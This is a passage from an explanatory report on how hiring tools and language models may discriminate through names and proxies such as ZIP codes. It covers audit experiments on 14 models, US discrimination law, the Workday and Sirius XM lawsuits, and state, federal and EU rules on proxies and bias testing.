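Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, repeated the analysis with ten field experiments that had varied the applicants' qualifications. The evidence of discrimination remained in the four housing studies. In the six labour-market studies, which covered ethnicity and sexual orientation, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. One of these was a surprising apparent penalty against British immigrants in Canada.

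These results weaken the case that hiring audits always find discrimination, but they don't show that half of the original findings were wrong. A corrected estimate can lose statistical significance only because the correction adds uncertainty.

### Name swaps across 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, without writing any reasoning. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero.

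GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Gap (points, positive favours White names) | Only the White name passed | Only the Black name passed |
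|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 pairs | 443 pairs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 pairs | 2,183 pairs |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 pairs | 1,421 pairs |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 pairs | 904 pairs |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 pairs | 895 pairs |

The gap comes entirely from pairs in which the two applicants received different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%. A model can be sensitive to names without favouring either race. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in almost 12% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but those answers favoured each race nearly equally often. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, because changing one White name to another might also change some answers.

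The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker than it looks, because only one model represents the older generation. Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 rated Black applicants higher, so the direction depends on the version or the task even for this model. The prompt Gao and colleagues used was also short and generic, and adding realistic details about a company can produce much larger gaps.

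### Does the objection about spread apply to models?

Heckman and Siegelman's objection has less force when a language model reads the applications, because the model's answer should depend only on the text if its randomness is set to zero. Neumark similarly argues that employers who see only identical paper applications should all make the same decision, unless the employers differ from one another or guess at qualities the applications don't show.

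A model could still behave as if the groups had different spreads. It might have learned to treat a qualification as less informative when it appears with a certain kind of name. Its assessments of applicants with such names would then stay closer to the middle, which would help weak applicants and hurt strong ones. A yes-or-no audit would find a gap in either direction, depending on how high the model's threshold was.

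This matters for comparing the 14 models, because their share of "yes" answers for the same applicants ranged from 13% to 91%. If models treated applicants with Black names as varying more in quality, models that accept most applicants would tend to favour White names, and models that reject most would tend to favour Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo fits this pattern, since it accepted almost everyone and favoured White names. GLM-5.1 doesn't, because it accepted 65% of applicants and still favoured Black names. Differences in acceptance rates are therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, but they could explain part of the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer models.

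Researchers could settle this with little effort by repeating the audit with résumés of several quality levels, or by asking each model for a score instead of a yes or no. A difference in average scores doesn't depend on the cutoff an employer later chooses.

### Salaries and added text

Keita and colleagues asked five models for salary estimates instead of pass-or-fail decisions. Each model assessed every version of the 2,484 résumés twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. When the models considered the whole profile, their average estimates were $756 to $2,715 higher for male versions than for female ones, or about 1% to 3%. The expert role narrowed this gap in 7 of 15 comparisons, widened it in 2, and made no significant difference in the rest.

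Racial differences varied much more between models. For each model, the researchers compared every pair of the six groups separately for men and women, which gave 30 comparisons. In the recruiter role, 19 were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian versions had the highest average rank, and White and Native American versions had the lowest.

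These rankings are difficult to attribute to race because each group had a different added sentence about memberships and activities, and Keita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these activities could count as relevant experience. The models also failed most often to identify the two lowest-ranked groups. They may have ranked applicants higher for having a clear minority background or for having more impressive sentences.

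The researchers did separate the name from the added text for gender. The male and female versions had different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. For 300 of the résumés, they paired each description with both a male and a female name line (name, title and pronouns). In the recruiter role, the male name line alone raised salary estimates by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models tested, and the male descriptions raised them in all four. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap between the male and female versions. The same experiment for race would pair Black names with the White group's sentence and White names with the Black group's sentence.

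### When a model summarises the résumé first

Some employers use one model to summarise résumés and another model or a person to judge the summaries. The name could then influence the decision through the summary, even if the judge never sees it. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Four models summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job.

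The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama's output included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name. Under a Black man's name, it included "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a record of responsibility than an ability. Across all the résumés, average tone and length barely differed between groups.

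Two models then scored each applicant's fit for the job on a scale from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the scores for the eight names differed by at least 2 points when Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
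| Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentences, the differences between group averages almost disappeared, but the scores for a single résumé varied more from name to name. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this variation.

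Much of the variation was probably unrelated to race. The researchers also had each model summarise the same résumé twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name altered the evaluative sentence a lot, repeating the summary with the same name also altered it a lot. Nghiem and colleagues suggest repeating summaries to find unstable cases and sending those to a person for review.

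An auditor of such a system should change the name before the first model reads the résumé. Comparing only applicants with equally good summaries would introduce included-variable bias, because the name may have influenced the summaries.

### What a name swap cannot detect

A model can treat identical résumés identically and still put equally capable applicants from one group at a disadvantage. The warehouse employer ignores race, so changing the name on a résumé would not affect its decisions. But its preference for diplomas gives White applicants a 6-point advantage over Black applicants who would do the job equally well.

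Gaebler and colleagues therefore describe name swaps as a conservative test. They also had GPT-3.5 rate the Texas applications with names, pronouns and other obvious clues removed, and the gaps in selection rates changed little. The remaining gaps could reflect real differences in quality, or the model may have given too much weight to certain credentials. The model could also have inferred race from the redacted applications, since a simple classifier predicted it from them quite accurately. This was one of the few such tests on real applications.

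An auditor could look for overvalued credentials by changing the credential instead of the name. If adding a diploma to otherwise identical résumés raised the chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and applicant records showed that 80% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants had one, the diploma would contribute 20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 6 points to the racial gap.

The auditor then needs to know how much a diploma should count. If people with diplomas did slightly better work, enough to justify 5 extra points instead of 20, then 1.5 points of the gap would reflect a difference in qualifications and 4.5 would come from overvaluing the diploma. The 5-point figure has to come from evidence about how well people with and without diplomas do the job, because more tests of the model can't supply it.

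## When using a proxy counts as unlawful discrimination

Title VII, the main US law against racial discrimination in employment, doesn't mention proxies. Whether an employer breaks it by relying on an applicant's address or college depends on why the employer uses that information and what effect it has. The law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens one group without adequate justification.

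### Intent and effect

An employer or a software company can use a proxy to discriminate on purpose. Judge Rita Lin gave a hypothetical example in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In the example, a vendor sells employers a screening tool that it knows rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but doesn't tell them. Lin used the example to show why vendors must sometimes be liable for intentional discrimination, since the employers didn't intend to discriminate.

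Lin quoted an appeals court ruling that intent requires more than an employer being "merely aware of the adverse consequences" for a protected group. The legal test is therefore narrower than Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, which covers any calculation that relies on a stand-in for race, regardless of intent.

Disparate impact requires no intent. Since 1991 Title VII has set out three steps for proving it:

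1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a racial disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The first step is difficult when a language model reads a whole application, because nobody may be able to tell which entry caused the disparity. Title VII lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated.

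In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, they generally regard this as evidence of a disparity. The result can depend on which applications are counted together. Suppose a tool passes 40% of White applicants for each of two jobs, but 24% of Black applicants for one job and 56% for the other. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each job, the overall pass rate is 40% for both groups, and combining the jobs hides the large disparity in the first.

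*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass an overall audit and still screen out Black applicants. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a study in which more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results were uneven enough to trigger federal scrutiny.

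### A model that favours nearby applicants

Suppose a model interviews 50% of applicants who live within five miles of a warehouse and 20% of those who live farther away. The warehouse is in a mostly White suburb, so 60% of its White applicants live nearby, compared with 20% of its Black applicants. The interview rates are

White: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

Black: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

The Black rate is 68% of the White rate, well below four-fifths.

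Favouring applicants with short commutes is disparate treatment if a manager added that preference to the model because the nearby neighbourhoods are White. It isn't disparate treatment if the manager wanted people who could cover a shift at short notice, even though the interview rates are the same in both cases.

It is less clear what happens if nobody chose the preference and the model learned it from past decisions. Earlier managers may have avoided applicants from Black neighbourhoods, and the current employer may not know that. If the employer discovers a racial disparity in the results and keeps using the model, that alone doesn't prove intent. An applicant would have a stronger argument for intentional discrimination if the employer kept using the model after discovering that it infers race from addresses and marks down applicants it classifies as Black, because the employer would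 then know that the model was using race. In Connecticut, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

A disparate impact claim would begin with the 12-point gap. The employer might respond that people with short commutes stay in the job longer. The Federal Trade Commission gave a similar example in a 2016 report on big data. One company found that employees who lived closer to work stayed longer, while another left distance out of its hiring algorithm because of concerns about racial discrimination.

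The employer's evidence would have to come from how people do the job, because past interview decisions show only which applicants earlier managers liked.

Even with good evidence about turnover, the employer could lose at the third step. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and White applicants, and the employer uses a new version of the model that gives distance less weight. It now interviews 38% of nearby applicants and 28% of the others. The total number of interviews stays the same, but the rates become 34% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a ratio of 88%. If turnover barely changed, this would be a promising alternative. Another would be to ask all applicants whether they can reach the warehouse by the start of the shift. Höltgen and Oliver's results suggest that such alternatives are often available, though each employer would have to confirm this with its own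 data.

Suppose homes near the warehouse are expensive, and the employer says it prefers applicants who seem well off. Title VII doesn't prohibit discrimination by class, so that explanation, if true, would be a defence to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to a claim of disparate impact. An employer can't justify a practice by showing that Black applicants fare worse only because fewer of them can afford to live nearby. Duke Power's diploma requirement also burdened Black workers partly because of the schooling they had received, and the company still had to show that the diploma was related to the job.

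Applying the law therefore doesn't require settling the whole dispute over whether class is a confounder or a mediator. It still requires separating qualifications from proxies, as researchers do with path-specific effects, but the employer must prove that a feature is a qualification.

### What Mobley v. Workday alleges

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a degree from Morehouse College. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and he alleges that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

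In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiff alleges that screening tools can infer race from features such as ZIP code, college and membership in certain groups. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it plausible that Workday's tools could tell from his application that he was African American. This provisional finding concerned only whether the tools could infer his race, and the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. It allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and left room to restore the dismissed claims if evidence of intent emerged.

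Workday had argued that these laws don't cover a software vendor. Lin disagreed, because employers had allegedly handed Workday's tools part of the job of rejecting applicants. Employers and their agents are both liable under Title VII, whether the agent uses software or a person. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

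Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and his rejections are weak evidence of racial discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row, but with a 1% chance per application, 37% would be. Chances vary greatly between jobs, and the same résumé may have the same weakness each time. Even an improbable run of rejections wouldn't show whether the reason was race, age, disability or something else, because showing that requires comparing the results of many applicants.

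The plaintiffs also allege, according to Lin's May 2025 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, that one tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends them less often. If that is true, employers' prejudices could influence the tool without anyone at Workday choosing a proxy.

The same ruling let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action, a type of group lawsuit that people must opt into, but only for the age claim. Dorrian notes in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that the suit also alleges that Workday's systems disproportionately disqualify Black and disabled applicants. The ruling did not allow a collective action on those claims.

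### The June 2026 ruling and the class hearing

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's objections to a later version of the complaint, which had added three plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four decisions:

- Claims under California's anti-discrimination law can continue, even for people outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
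- One plaintiff can allege that hiring tools infer illness from proxies such as medical leave.
- Another plaintiff can't add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had never asked permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs can't add a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, for the same reason.

The ruling on Asian Americans was procedural and doesn't mean the tools treat them fairly. Lin also didn't decide whether the tools infer anyone's race or cause Black applicants to do worse. Mobley's original race claim wasn't in dispute and continues.

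Workday denies wrongdoing and said, in a statement quoted by Sellers, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if this is accurate, it doesn't rebut a disparate impact claim, because a qualification such as Mobley's Morehouse degree can also be a proxy for race.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of many other applicants. The request came late, and Lin had already criticised their lawyers for doing little to gather evidence in a case that might involve hundreds of millions of people (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026).

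Workday opposed the request on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that the proposed classes cover three different features, which each employer turns on and configures separately. It also noted that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

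This last point weakens the inference that the software caused a rejection, but it doesn't show that the software has no effect. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A more informative test would be whether the gap between Black and White applicants' success rates at each employer changed after the employer enabled a feature.

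Lin will hear arguments about the class on 9 March 2027. Certifying it would establish that the applicants' claims have enough in common for one case, not that Workday discriminated.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

A second case targets an employer instead of a vendor. Arshon Harper, an African American applicant, sued the radio company Sirius XM in Michigan on 4 August 2025 after applying for about 150 of its jobs. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* reports that the company rejected him for every job, while the National Law Review reports that it rejected him for all but one.

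Harper alleges that Sirius XM's screening software, iCIMS, scored applicants using schools, ZIP codes and employment histories that stand in for race. Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* says he claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment claim would require evidence that Sirius XM meant the software to discriminate. The disparate treatment claim against Workday lacked evidence of intent.

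The case was still open in August 2026, when Metz Lewis described it as one to watch. Sirius XM had asked the judge to decide the case from the written claims alone. It filed its final arguments for that request on 12 March, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a court-records service. There appears to be no public ruling on whether the alleged proxies had any effect.

### What different rules mean by "proxy"

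Illinois and California have adopted rules that mention proxies, mainly out of concern that automated tools will disadvantage protected groups. The federal government has also mentioned proxies, in guidance aimed largely at diversity programmes.

The Illinois law, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". It doesn't define "proxy", so the warehouse employer could argue that it uses ZIP codes to estimate commutes, not race. That might answer the ZIP code prohibition, but the other prohibition would still apply if the preference had a discriminatory effect.

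California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, and it sets no threshold for how close the correlation must be. Using a proxy is unlawful in California only if it discriminates and the employer has no valid defence, such as business necessity. Distance from the warehouse might well count as a proxy, but the employer could still try to justify using it.

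The US Justice Department's guidance from July 2025 applies to organisations that receive federal funding. It describes "unlawful proxies" as neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for race or another protected characteristic. Its examples include recruiting from particular places or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants about obstacles they have overcome when the aim is to favour certain groups. The guidance explains how the department interprets the law but doesn't create new legal duties.

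The Justice Department may regard Florida A&M, the historically Black university that Marcus Jean-Baptiste attended, as an unlawful proxy if the warehouse starts recruiting there mainly to hire more Black workers. Under its guidance, the model's preference for short commutes would not be an unlawful proxy if the employer adopted it to reduce turnover, even though it lowers the share of Black applicants who get interviews. State rules could treat that preference as discriminatory. An employer that avoided a ZIP code because its residents were Black would violate all of these rules.

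The federal government has also moved away from enforcing disparate impact law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to stop this enforcement, according to Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. An executive order can't amend Title VII, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims, as Mobley is doing. But without an agency's help, they have to gather the evidence of a disparity themselves.

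### Testing for a disparity without race data

Measuring a racial disparity requires knowing the applicants' race. Many employers ask for it on a voluntary form and keep the answers away from the people who make hiring decisions. Applicants can leave the form blank, and a vendor may not have access to the answers its customers collect.

Missing answers can hide a disparity. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 Black applicants, 200 of whom live nearby. If all 200 state their race but only 300 of the other 800 do, the measured interview rate for Black applicants will be

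0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%

instead of 26%. If White applicants' answers don't depend on where they live, the measured ratio will be 32 / 38 = 84%, and the model will seem to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

This problem matters under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates or scores by race and sex every year, and to publish a summary. The audit normally uses records of real applicants, or other test data if there are too few records. City guidance doesn't allow auditors to estimate missing race data, so they can't use BISG. This rule avoids the errors of estimated race but leaves applicants who didn't report their race out of the comparison, although the summary must state how many there were.

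Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the disparity but not to reduce it. The warehouse could report a ratio of 68% and keep its model without violating the city law, although the published figure might help an applicant bring a claim under Title VII. Mills puts the city law's penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

A name-swap test avoids missing data because the auditor assigns each application a race, but it would miss the disparity from the preference for short commutes.

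Employers may also hesitate to test because a bad result could become evidence against them. California's regulations encourage testing by making anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. In the Workday case, a discovery ruling protected some bias-testing data, but according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday had to hand over its EEO-1 documents. These relate to the yearly workforce counts by race and sex that large employers give the government, which cover only employees and so can't show how a tool treated the people it rejected.

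An employer that finds a disparity can't correct it by adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, which Title VII forbids. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because few Black candidates had passed. The city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The Court allowed employers to consider race when designing a fair test before anyone takes it. Reducing the weight on distance for all future applicants is therefore safer than adding points for Black applicants or discarding a completed round of scores.

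EU privacy law prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for filtering job applications. They may process such data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

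Applicants still don't have to state their race, so a developer could have too little data for a reliable test. The permission also doesn't cover the employers that use developers' tools, who usually hold the applications. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users of AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk, so employers need to check for amendments before relying on the 2024 text.
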